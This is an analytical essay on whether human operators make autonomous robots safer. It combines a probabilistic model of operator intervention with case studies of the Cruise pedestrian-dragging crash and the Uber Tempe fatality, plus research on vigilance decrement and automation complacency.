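# Does a Human Operator Make Autonomous Robots Safer?

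## The argument for keeping an operator

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves without a person steering each movement. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, legged inspection robots and household vacuum cleaners, which differ greatly in how much damage they can do. Many of these machines are supervised by a person who can step in. The usual argument is that this makes them safer, because the person can see when a machine is going wrong and stop it before it injures someone or wrecks itself. That holds only if several things go right in sequence and the person doesn't cause other problems.

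In March 2026, a humanoid robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, began dancing beside some diners and struck their table, sending chopsticks and condiments flying. It kept dancing for another minute while staff struggled to hold it, according to Fox Business in *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. Anyone in the room could see that something was wrong. But people had also helped to cause the accident. Employees said a colleague had ordered the high-energy dance by mistake, according to ABC7 News in *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026). The company said the robot was closer to the table than usual at a guest's request.

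Jesse Newton's Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, started its scheduled run at 1:30 a.m. and drove over a mess his dog had left in the living room. It kept cleaning, soiling the carpet and leaving a 25-foot trail through the house, according to NBC New York's account of his Facebook post. A person in the room would have stopped it within seconds, but the family slept until about 3 a.m. Newton then destroyed the robot by washing it without taking the batteries out.

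### Failure, harm and four human roles

A robot's stack is the hardware and software it uses to sense, decide and move. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's *Dependability and its Threats* defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. This can happen because the system doesn't meet its specification or because the specification describes its function badly. Haidilao denied any programming malfunction, and the dance may well have run as written. It was still a failure, because a restaurant doesn't want its robot to knock things off a table while dancing.

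Electropedia's entry *harm* (2013) gives the standard definition of harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This includes broken crockery and a robot ruining itself. A dangerous failure is one that will lead to harm if nobody steps in.

An operator is a person who has the power to intervene in what a robot is doing, from on board, from beside it or from a distance. A person can have one of four roles while a robot works:

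- Direct control. The person moves the robot. When they do this from a distance it is teleoperation.
- Continuous watching. The robot runs itself and the person watches throughout, ready to take over. The safety driver in a test car does this job; Tesla's term is safety monitor.
- Help on request. The robot runs itself and contacts a person when it detects trouble. In remote assistance the distant person gives advice while the robot stays in control.
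- None. No person takes part, as with Newton's vacuum cleaner at night.

A robot is operator-free when nobody has the job of watching it and nobody can take control of it in real time. It is still operator-free if remote helpers answer its questions, as long as they can only give advice.

For safety, these roles differ in who has to notice a failure. A watching operator can in principle catch a silent failure, one the robot does not detect or report, while a helper who waits for the robot to call will never hear about it. The familiar safety argument is therefore mostly an argument for continuous watching. It also involves an awkward handover, because a safety driver who grabs the wheel switches from watching to direct control in the middle of an emergency.

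### Where the argument comes from

Engineers call the oversight of a largely self-running machine supervisory control, an idea most closely associated with Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) trace the term to an analogy with managing staff that Ferrell and Sheridan drew in 1967. A manager gives general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer does the work of the staff. The human supervisor repeatedly plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary, and learns from what happened to plan better.

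The simplest example for keeping an operator is a lift. The operator sees a passenger about to step in as the doors begin to close, presses the "door open" button, and the doors reverse. This is the most favourable case for an operator, because the hazard is in plain view, the operator has little else to look at, the doors are slow and there is one obvious button. An operator supervising a car at motorway speed has none of these advantages.

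Early designers kept a person to do what the machine could not, as well as to catch its mistakes. When Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, no robot could carry out a one-off task on the seabed alone. A sensible division of labor gave the computer the quick local movements and the person the parts of the job that were different every time. Similarly, Sheridan and Hennessy trusted people in nonroutine situations because engineers could not quantify what they wanted from the system or write down the equations that governed it.

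Part of that reason is out of date, because a robot that learns to drive or walk from data does not need anyone to write the equations by hand. It is still difficult to specify good behaviour for a situation that nobody imagined. Even in 1984, machines did some of the emergency work. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, automatic systems start the primary response to extreme abnormalities, while the human takes the follow-up actions and manages the less threatening failures.

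### Mindell's case for people, and the case against them

David Mindell, an MIT historian and engineer who has piloted robotic submersibles and flies aircraft, extended the argument to modern robots in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. He rejects three ideas he calls myths, which Hathaway quotes in a review also titled *Our Robots, Ourselves*. The first is that technology progresses in a line from hands-on work to remote work to full autonomy. The second is that machines take over human jobs without changing them. Mindell argues that automation tends to make the task more complex and often adds to the workload. The third is that robots can operate entirely on their own.

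Mindell's evidence is historical, and *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015) describes the main examples. Engineers long expected fully automatic submersibles to be the next step in deep-sea exploration, but as communications improved, vehicles with even a little human contact turned out to be more effective. Apollo astronauts were at first expected to be passengers, but they ended up using the computer to land on the Moon themselves. Airline pilots, he says, constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers, and he calls people "the glue that hold the system together".

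The point most relevant to safety is that people on the spot see things designers could not easily foresee. Full autonomy, Mindell told IEEE Spectrum in October 2015, assumes that engineers have understood the task and the environment completely before the trip begins. He wanted robotics to aim for the "perfect five", the middle of a ten-point scale of automation based on Sheridan's work. He made an exception for places with well-controlled conditions, such as college campuses, military bases and Disney World. Of ordinary roads, he asked, "Who has demonstrated a fully autonomous car that is safer?"

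That was a fair question in 2015. Companies have since put cars with nobody at the wheel into commercial service, so accident records can now help answer it. He also warned that across a whole country's traffic, even minute software flaws would cause thousands of deaths. That is true, but human flaws multiply across the same traffic, so the size of the fleet doesn't show whether software or human drivers cause deaths at a lower rate.

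Mindell's history also supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. Submersibles and Apollo show that people made the machines more useful, not that they made them safer. The airliner example does concern safety, but a pilot who constantly makes corrections stays busy. *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, by Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, contrasts the highly interactive jobs of pilots and air traffic controllers with that of a person who does very little for most of the shift and then suddenly has to act, which is much closer to operating a nuclear or chemical plant. The paper quotes the psychologist James Reason, who thought plant operators' work might as well have been designed by specialists to be "wholly ill-matched to the strengths and weaknesses of human cognition". Mindell's best evidence therefore comes from people whose work differs from a safety driver's.

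The opposing case is that the person is the weak part. Guarino, in *The Case for the Steering Wheel and Against Truly Driverless Cars*, puts the popular version as "Human drivers are bad", with the corollary that sensors should replace them. This combines the claim that people are worse than machines at driving with the claim that they are bad at supervising a machine that drives. Someone can accept either claim without the other, since a mediocre driver might still be an excellent last check on a robot that fails in ways no human would. The claim about supervision is the one that threatens the argument for an operator, and it is an old one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator that designers hoped to eliminate.

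Alexander and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They accept standing by to intervene as a legitimate "safety function" with a long record, mostly in supervising other people and machines with little autonomy. But they ask anyone who relies on it to show that the operator will perform it reliably, a step they say is often missing from discussions of autonomous systems. They warn against the false comfort of answering every hazard with "It's ok, the operator will prevent that". They also give Mindell's side some support, saying that designers poorly understand what human workers contribute and may find out only after removing them. One experiment found that air traffic controllers had few problems working without their paper flight strips in the short term, but it did not examine the various ways controllers used the strips over longer periods.

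### The argument as a chain

The disagreement gets easier to handle once the argument is in pieces. For an operator to prevent harm from a given dangerous failure, four things have to happen:

1. The failure is visible to the operator, with probability *s*. Some sign of it must reach the person's eyes, ears or screen before the harm does.
2. The operator notices it, with probability *n*, given that it is visible.
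3. There is time to act, with probability *t*, given that the operator has noticed.
4. The response is correct, with probability *c*, given all of the above. This includes deciding to act at all.

Earlier work has broken the task down in similar ways. According to the failure-detection review *Lessons Lost*, Curry and Gai (1976) divided the response to a system failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) requires that a test car's supervisor be alert, respond in time and manage failures adequately, and that the car's pattern of failures be compatible with human supervision.

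Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance that all four succeed is their product, *s·n·t·c*. This product can never exceed its smallest factor. If only a fifth of a robot's dangerous failures are visible from where the operator sits, even a perfectly alert and skilful operator will prevent at most a fifth of them. The product can also be low when every step is fairly reliable. To prevent 90% of dangerous failures with four equally reliable steps, each step has to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

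Now suppose that the robot alone has dangerous failures at a rate λ, and that the operator's interventions themselves cause harm at a rate μ. A safety driver may snatch the wheel from a car that was coping and hit a barrier. Someone may cut the power to a walking robot, which then falls on the person next to it. With an operator, the rate of harmful events is

λ(1 − *s·n·t·c*) + μ

The first term is the failures that get past the operator and the second is the harm that the operator adds. Without an operator the rate is just λ. The operator lowers the total only if

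λ·*s·n·t·c* > μ

or, to put it another way, only if λ is greater than μ divided by *s·n·t·c*.

As an example with invented numbers, let *s* = 0.8, *n* = 0.7, *t* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9, so that their product is about 0.30, and let interventions cause 0.05 harmful events per 1,000 hours of operation.

| Robot alone (λ) | Prevented by operator | Added by operator (μ) | Total with operator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
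| 1 | 0.302 | 0.05 | 0.748 | about 25% less harm |
| 0.165 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.165 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.05 | 0.120 | about 20% more harm |

*Harmful events per 1,000 hours, all figures invented.*

The same person, with the same skill and attention, makes the first robot safer and the last one more dangerous, only because the last one fails less often. The crossover lies near 0.165 failures per 1,000 hours, or one in about 6,000 hours. A better operator would lower it. If there were always enough time to act (*t* = 1), the product would rise to about 0.50 and the crossover would drop to just under 0.1. If interventions could do no harm, there would be no crossover, and an operator who ever prevented anything would be worth having on safety grounds. Pressing stop on a slow vacuum cleaner is almost harmless, but cutting a drone's motors in flight can cause serious harm.

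The inequality shows only whether an operator lowers the rate of harm. Where an operator does not lower it, the robot may still be far too dangerous to run, with or without a person watching.

The operator's effect is also hard to measure directly. At λ = 0.1, the invented operator raises the rate of harmful events from 0.10 to 0.12 per 1,000 hours. If these events are independent, detecting that difference at two standard deviations would take about 2.2 million hours of running with an operator and as many without one, or roughly 250 robot-years of each. At λ = 1, about 110,000 hours of each would be enough. Developers of a good robot can rarely wait for such a trial, which is a practical reason to examine the four steps one at a time.

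Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a close relative of this calculation. They ask whether a person or an automatic system should have the job of detecting failures, and answer by expected value. Their method needs the probability of misses and false alarms for each candidate, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of failure. Leaving aside the value of correct decisions, the expected cost of a candidate has the form

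P(failure) × P(miss) × cost of a miss + P(no failure) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

When failures are rare, nearly all operating time is free of them, so a small tendency to react to nonexistent failures can outweigh a strong ability to catch real ones. The rate μ plays much the same role in the robot's case. But Sheridan and Parasuraman choose between a person and a machine for one job, whereas a safety driver is added to a machine that already has some automatic safeguards. λ should therefore count only the dangerous failures that those safeguards don't handle.

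### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all harmful events as equal. An operator who prevents nine scraped bumpers but fails to prevent one collision with a pedestrian has a 90% success rate, yet the car is not acceptably safe. Fixing this requires calculating the chain separately for each type of failure and weighting the results by severity, which takes far more data than is usually available. The formula also treats prevention as all or nothing, although braking late can make an otherwise fatal collision survivable. Similarly, the restaurant staff may well have saved some dishes by holding on to the robot.

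The quantities also depend on one another. Operators who are told to step in at the slightest doubt will catch more failures, but they will also interrupt the robot more often when nothing is wrong, which raises μ. Their threshold for stepping in also depends on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on how trustworthy the system seems, which can differ from how trustworthy it is.

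The formula also assumes that λ is the same whether or not anyone is watching. Mindell would object, with some justification, because the small corrections he credits to pilots stop trouble before it becomes a failure, and a count of dramatic rescues would miss them. An operator could also have the opposite effect, since a company that relies on its operators may deploy a weaker stack than it otherwise would. Alexander and colleagues advise safety engineers to begin by analysing the system without any feature that exists purely for safety, including an operator, which amounts to finding λ first.

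An operator on board is also one more person the robot can hurt. Taking the crew off a vehicle removes that risk, though people still work around it. Alexander and colleagues mention a British Army officer in Afghanistan who died trying to retrieve a downed drone.

The most serious simplification is to treat *n* as a fixed number. People tend to lose attention when they watch for rare events, and a better robot fails more rarely. Koopman and Osyk's demand that the pattern of failures suit human supervision allows for this possibility, but the formula as it stands does not. If the invented robot improves until it fails 0.3 times per 1,000 hours and *n* stays at 0.7, the operator is clearly worth having, preventing about 0.09 harmful events per 1,000 hours and causing 0.05. If *n* has halved to 0.35, the operator prevents only about 0.045 and does slightly more harm than good. A steeper loss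 of attention could even outweigh the improvement in the robot. If the robot's failure rate λ falls from 1 to 0.8 while *n* falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the total rate of harm rises from 0.75 to 0.78 per 1,000 hours.

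## Which failures a person can see

The first factor in the chain is visibility, *s*. Because λ excludes the failures that the robot's own safeguards handle, *s* depends on how many of the remaining failures a person can see.

Suppose a robot has 100 dangerous failures and detects 80 of them, and a person watching would also see 80 of the 100. If the person's misses are unrelated to the robot's, the person sees 16 of the 20 failures that the robot missed, and *s* is 0.8. If the person misses the same 20 as the robot, *s* is zero, even though the person still sees 80% of all failures. Knowing how many failures an operator sees overall is therefore little help in estimating *s* unless we also know how independent the operator's misses are from the robot's.

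### Why a robot misses its own failures

A self-driving car's perception software turns camera images and laser measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Its planning software then chooses a path that avoids everything on the list. If perception leaves a pedestrian off the list, the path may run through her, and checking the path against the list won't reveal the error, because the list comes from the same faulty perception. Newton's Roomba presumably had no category for dog mess, so its data would have looked like those from an ordinary night's cleaning.

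Robots catch some failures by comparing measurements that should agree. If a wheel is spinning faster than the car is moving, it is slipping. But the comparison only works when the original error hasn't affected both measurements, and it often shows that something is wrong without showing what.

How independently a person can check a robot depends on where they get their information. Someone standing next to the robot can use their own eyes and ears. Someone watching its raw video from another city interprets the scene independently but relies on the robot's cameras, so a dirty lens or a blind spot limits what both the person and the robot can see. If the screen shows only a diagram of the objects that the software has detected, it will omit any pedestrian the software missed. A remote helper can also misread a clear picture, as one did with a school bus in Austin.

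A safety driver on board can see the road but not what the software detects, and may learn that the car has missed a pedestrian only when it fails to slow down. A screen that drew the detected objects over the raw video would reveal the mistake sooner to someone looking at it.

### Sorting failures by who can see them

| | A person can see it | A person can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot can detect it** | The robot is stuck against a wall | A motor is overheating inside its casing, or a sensor has developed a fault |
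| **The robot can't detect it** | An arm drops a cup and carries on as if it were still holding it | The robot's estimate of its position is slowly drifting, or its map is wrong |

Continuous watching is useful mainly for failures that a person can see but the robot doesn't detect. When the robot detects a failure, it can stop or call someone, so nobody needs to watch it constantly, provided that it responds properly. When neither the robot nor the operator can detect a failure, the operator can't help until it has some visible effect. For example, a robot's position estimate can drift without any visible sign in the middle of an empty warehouse until the robot clips a shelf.

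Better equipment changes where failures belong in the table. A force sensor in the gripper lets the arm detect the dropped cup, and a temperature reading on the operator's screen lets the operator notice the hot motor. Learned failure detectors, which are programs trained to recognise when a robot is going wrong, can catch some of the failures in the lower left corner.

On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, had failures of several of these kinds. A work order at 4:33 a.m. recorded that the car had flagged its right front camera for recalibration, a fault that a passer-by would not have noticed. Technicians cleaned the sensors and finished the calibration tests before noon. That evening the car ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street.

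### The Cruise collision

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and criticises some of their conclusions. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Exponent's report is also heavily redacted.

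The Cruise car had no passengers and no safety driver. At 9:29 p.m. it was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green, and a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
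|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, and the car has sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
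| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest after about 20 feet |

*Times from Exponent and Koopman.*

The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, and did not predict what would happen if they hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software identified her only intermittently. It eventually braked for an unidentified object, which it was programmed to treat as a possible person.

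The dragging came from a separate error. After a collision, the software inferred which side of the car had made contact from the positions of tracked objects just before impact. By then the woman was so close that the car's lidars, sensors that measure distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. It therefore tried to pull over out of traffic to reach a stable stopped state, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put.

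Even then, the car didn't need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to end a pull-over. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. This error belongs in the lower right corner of the table because nobody looking at the street could have seen it.

The car made the second movement because its software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. Exponent rejects the explanation that the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. After a collision, the car treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as it would a person, so a confident "pedestrian" label would have made no difference. Exponent also found that no hardware or software component had failed to work as built in a way that could have contributed, so the car would have passed a self-test for broken parts.

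The car's data included the evidence the software needed, because the wide-angle left camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped dragging her when it detected a difference between its wheel speeds, caused by her body resisting the car's motion. This check worked without identifying a person under the car, and it may have saved her from much worse harm, since the car could have continued pulling over for up to 100 feet.

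### What people could have seen

Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) explains that they helped when a car sent a request, but neither drove the cars nor watched them continuously. The car in the dragging mishap did send a request, but it stood still for only a twentieth of a second and didn't wait for an answer.

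A three-second clip of the impact reached Arizona within seconds, and staff had live video and sound, apparently slightly delayed, within about five seconds of the impact. By then the car had been dragging the woman for roughly three seconds. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one remote operator saw her "flung onto hood" and added, "You could see and hear the bumps," while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify these accounts, because one operator declined an interview and the other didn't reply. If the notes are right, a person could interpret the scene correctly through the robot's cameras, but only after the harm had begun, so the failure counts as not visible for the purposes of *s*.

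About three minutes after the crash, the remote staff received a 14-second clip that showed the collision but not the dragging. A bystander called the emergency services. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did so, although the remote staff knew that the car had hit a pedestrian.

A person on board would have been in a far better position to notice the failure. Exponent concluded that an alert, attentive driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver would have seen the woman on the bonnet and felt the wheel go over her, without needing to work out which side of the car she had hit. The car moved off 1.8 seconds after the impact, so a driver who reacted to any of this in time could have kept it still. This is strong evidence that the failure was visible from inside the car, but it doesn't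 show that a safety driver, after hours of uneventful watching, would have been as alert as the driver Exponent assumed.

It is less clear whether a person could have prevented the car from hitting her at all. Exponent thinks probably not, because a driver would have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop (two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 to brake), and the Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. But Koopman argues that a safety driver could have slowed down before the Nissan hit her, because a pedestrian stranded in traffic is already a danger sign. She stopped in the next lane 4.7 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, which is enough time even on Exponent's slower estimate of 4.2 seconds. Koopman's case therefore depends on the driver braking for someone in the next lane, and Exponent says some reasonable drivers would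 not have reacted even to the Nissan hitting her.

### What followed for Cruise

Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. They told regulators about the Nissan but didn't mention the dragging themselves. They played a 45-second recording that showed everything, but poor internet connections spoiled several of the showings. On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. Koopman thinks the suspension arguably had more to do with regulators feeling duped than with the crash itself.

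Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the systems of 950 vehicles and estimated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would have one to ten such collisions annually, though the company's chief executive had called the accident an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise's updated software would have kept the car stationary.

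Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The woman survived with severe injuries and reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine (Claims Journal, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. GM now concentrates on cars that people own and plans to extend "eyes-off" driving to pickups and SUVs (Compton, *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs*, 2026).

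The recording showed nine camera views at once, with the dragging in one of them. A Cruise vice president who helped present it to the mayor's office said she hadn't known about the dragging and didn't notice it. City emergency officials, who deal with crashes regularly and saw the recording without connection problems, did notice and asked questions. The two audiences watched under different conditions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that whether a failure gets noticed depends partly on who is watching.

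### Does expertise help?

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, January 2026) tested this more carefully. Twenty-seven people (11 novices, 11 intermediates and five experienced operators) each supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four unfamiliar tunnels. Their view came entirely from the robot: a 3D map it built as it went, its planned route, its camera feeds and some status information.

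The researchers built one failure into each tunnel. In three tunnels the robot got stuck, once in a narrow passage, once at a dead end, and once near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. In the other tunnel it reached a junction and chose a long passage it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. The robot's movements were recorded in advance, so every participant saw the same behaviour. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. This ended the run, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

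Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, reacting to plain signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. The other two groups waited until nearer the built-in failure, giving the robot a chance to free itself. In the follow-up simulations, the robot covered more ground after help from either of these groups than it did alone, while help from novices made no significant difference. Some novices made things worse, for instance by sending the robot into the narrow tunnel. Novices were still about as confident as experienced operators, averaging 7.0 out of 10 against 6.8, though only 19 people gave usable confidence ratings.

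The group differences may not be reliable. The experienced group had five operators, which is very small, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The timing analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

The wrong turn is the most interesting result for *s*. Only a few people recognised and corrected it, and overall the robot did better alone in that tunnel than with human help. Unlike a stuck robot, this one kept driving normally, so the mistake showed only on the map. The study's design also explains part of the result, because the wrong turn came near the end of the run and anyone who had already used their one intervention never saw it. We can't tell from the study how many people would have missed it if they had all watched to the end.

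Afterwards, most participants said they would rather have the robot ask for help than decide for themselves when to step in. Jiang and colleagues report that this preference was especially strong among novices, although expertise had no statistically significant effect on it. They want robots to ask for help and also let people step in unprompted, because novices benefit from an explicit prompt, while experienced operators can often judge for themselves and would find constant prompts annoying. They suggest that a robot could estimate its operator's expertise from their behaviour and adjust how often it asks.

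There is another reason to keep both. A robot can detect fairly easily that it has stopped making progress, so it could have requested help in the tunnels where it got stuck. Nothing would have prompted a request at the wrong turn, because the robot's own planner had chosen that turn.

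## Whether the person watching notices

The second factor in the chain, *n*, is the probability that the operator notices a visible failure. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, all four runs contained a failure, but a safety driver may go weeks without a dangerous one and then have a few seconds to spot it. Psychologists have studied this kind of waiting since the Second World War and have repeatedly found that people are bad at it.

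### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, as *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts. He had people watch a dial for two hours. Its pointer moved in small, equal steps, and they had to report whenever it jumped two steps at once.

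The observers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this loss the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the full loss occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. The share of signals that people detected fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two. These figures don't translate directly into a value of *n* for a safety driver. A pedestrian in the road is much easier to see than a double step on a dial, which should make *n* higher. But dangerous failures are far rarer than 30 an hour, and people detect rare signals less accurately.

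Psychologists still disagree about what goes wrong. The observer may become less able to tell a signal from the background, may see just as well but want to be surer before responding, or may stop attending for a while by looking away or daydreaming. Baddeley and Colquhoun tested the first two explanations in 1969 by showing people a row of six disks every two seconds and asking them to report when one was slightly larger. As time passed, people reported fewer real signals and fewer false ones, but their ability to tell signals from non-signals did not change, so they had become more cautious about responding. But a 2021 analysis by McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes at once, and the review concludes that no single explanation will cover every case.

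Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

### Why a sensible observer misses rare failures

Some of this caution is reasonable. Suppose a safety driver gives each moment of driving a score for how wrong it looks. Normal moments average 0 and failures average 2, but both vary with a standard deviation of 1, so some normal moments look worse than some failures. The driver steps in whenever the score passes a threshold. If a fraction *p* of moments are failures, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes overall is

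1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

| Moments that are failures | Best threshold | Failures caught | Normal moments interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

*Invented example, with normally distributed scores.*

The driver's eyesight is the same in every row. When failures are rare, nearly every odd-looking moment is harmless, so a driver who wants to be right as often as possible lets most of them pass. Real observers seem to do something similar. *The vigilance decrement* describes an analysis of 30 published studies in which people at first overestimated how common signals were, then responded less often to match the true rate.

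Missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking for nothing. If the driver counts a miss as 99 times as bad as a needless intervention, the best threshold in the bottom row drops back to 1.0 and they catch 84% of failures again. But they also intervene needlessly about 19 times for every failure they catch, and each needless intervention adds to μ, the harm that the operator causes.

An automatic warning has the same difficulty. It might detect 90% of failures but also go off falsely once every ten hours. If the robot fails once in 1,000 hours, then in 10,000 hours there will be nine true warnings and 1,000 false ones. An operator who has learned to ignore half of all warnings will respond to only 45% of the failures. If engineers make the robot ten times as reliable but leave the warning as it is, only about one warning in 1,100 will be real, and the operator will have even less reason to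 respond.

### Complacency and loss of skill

Mackworth's observers had no machine to rely on, while an operator may reasonably expect the robot to handle most problems itself. In this research, complacency means monitoring an automatic system too little because it usually works.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the varying one.

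When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This is the best evidence in the operator's favour, because it suggests that complacency depends on having other work to do. A company could therefore give its safety drivers no other duties. But these sessions lasted only half an hour, and a person who has to monitor for a whole shift may start doing something else.

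Bainbridge had described a deeper problem ten years earlier in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, and then ask the same operator to check the automation. She also observed that people lose skills they don't use, so an operator who takes over only in emergencies will be out of practice when the work is hardest.

Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from the stall that followed. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), two of the three pilots had significant flying experience only in highly automated Airbuses, and one explanation for the failed recovery is that they had lost basic skills. The pilots knew the autopilot had disconnected, so their trouble was mainly in understanding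 the situation and responding to it.

Mica Endsley, an engineer, studied this loss of understanding as the "out-of-the-loop" problem. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer program, which then failed. Those who had left more of the work to the program understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after it failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working through a problem to passively receiving answers. A driver who is awake and watching the road can still have this difficulty.

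### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

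The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was going about 44 mph. Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software in control.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Relabels her an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | Relabels her a vehicle, standing still |
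| 3.9 | Predicts that this vehicle will continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Relabels her a bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Relabels her an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Relabels her a bicycle in the car's path, which it can no longer steer around, and begins a one-second delay |
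| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

*Based on NTSB's reconstruction.*

The sensors had Herzberg in view for more than five seconds, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though she was steadily crossing the road. Uber also hadn't programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks, although the company trained its safety drivers for this and they routinely met such pedestrians. The failure was silent because the software reported no fault, but a person could see it.

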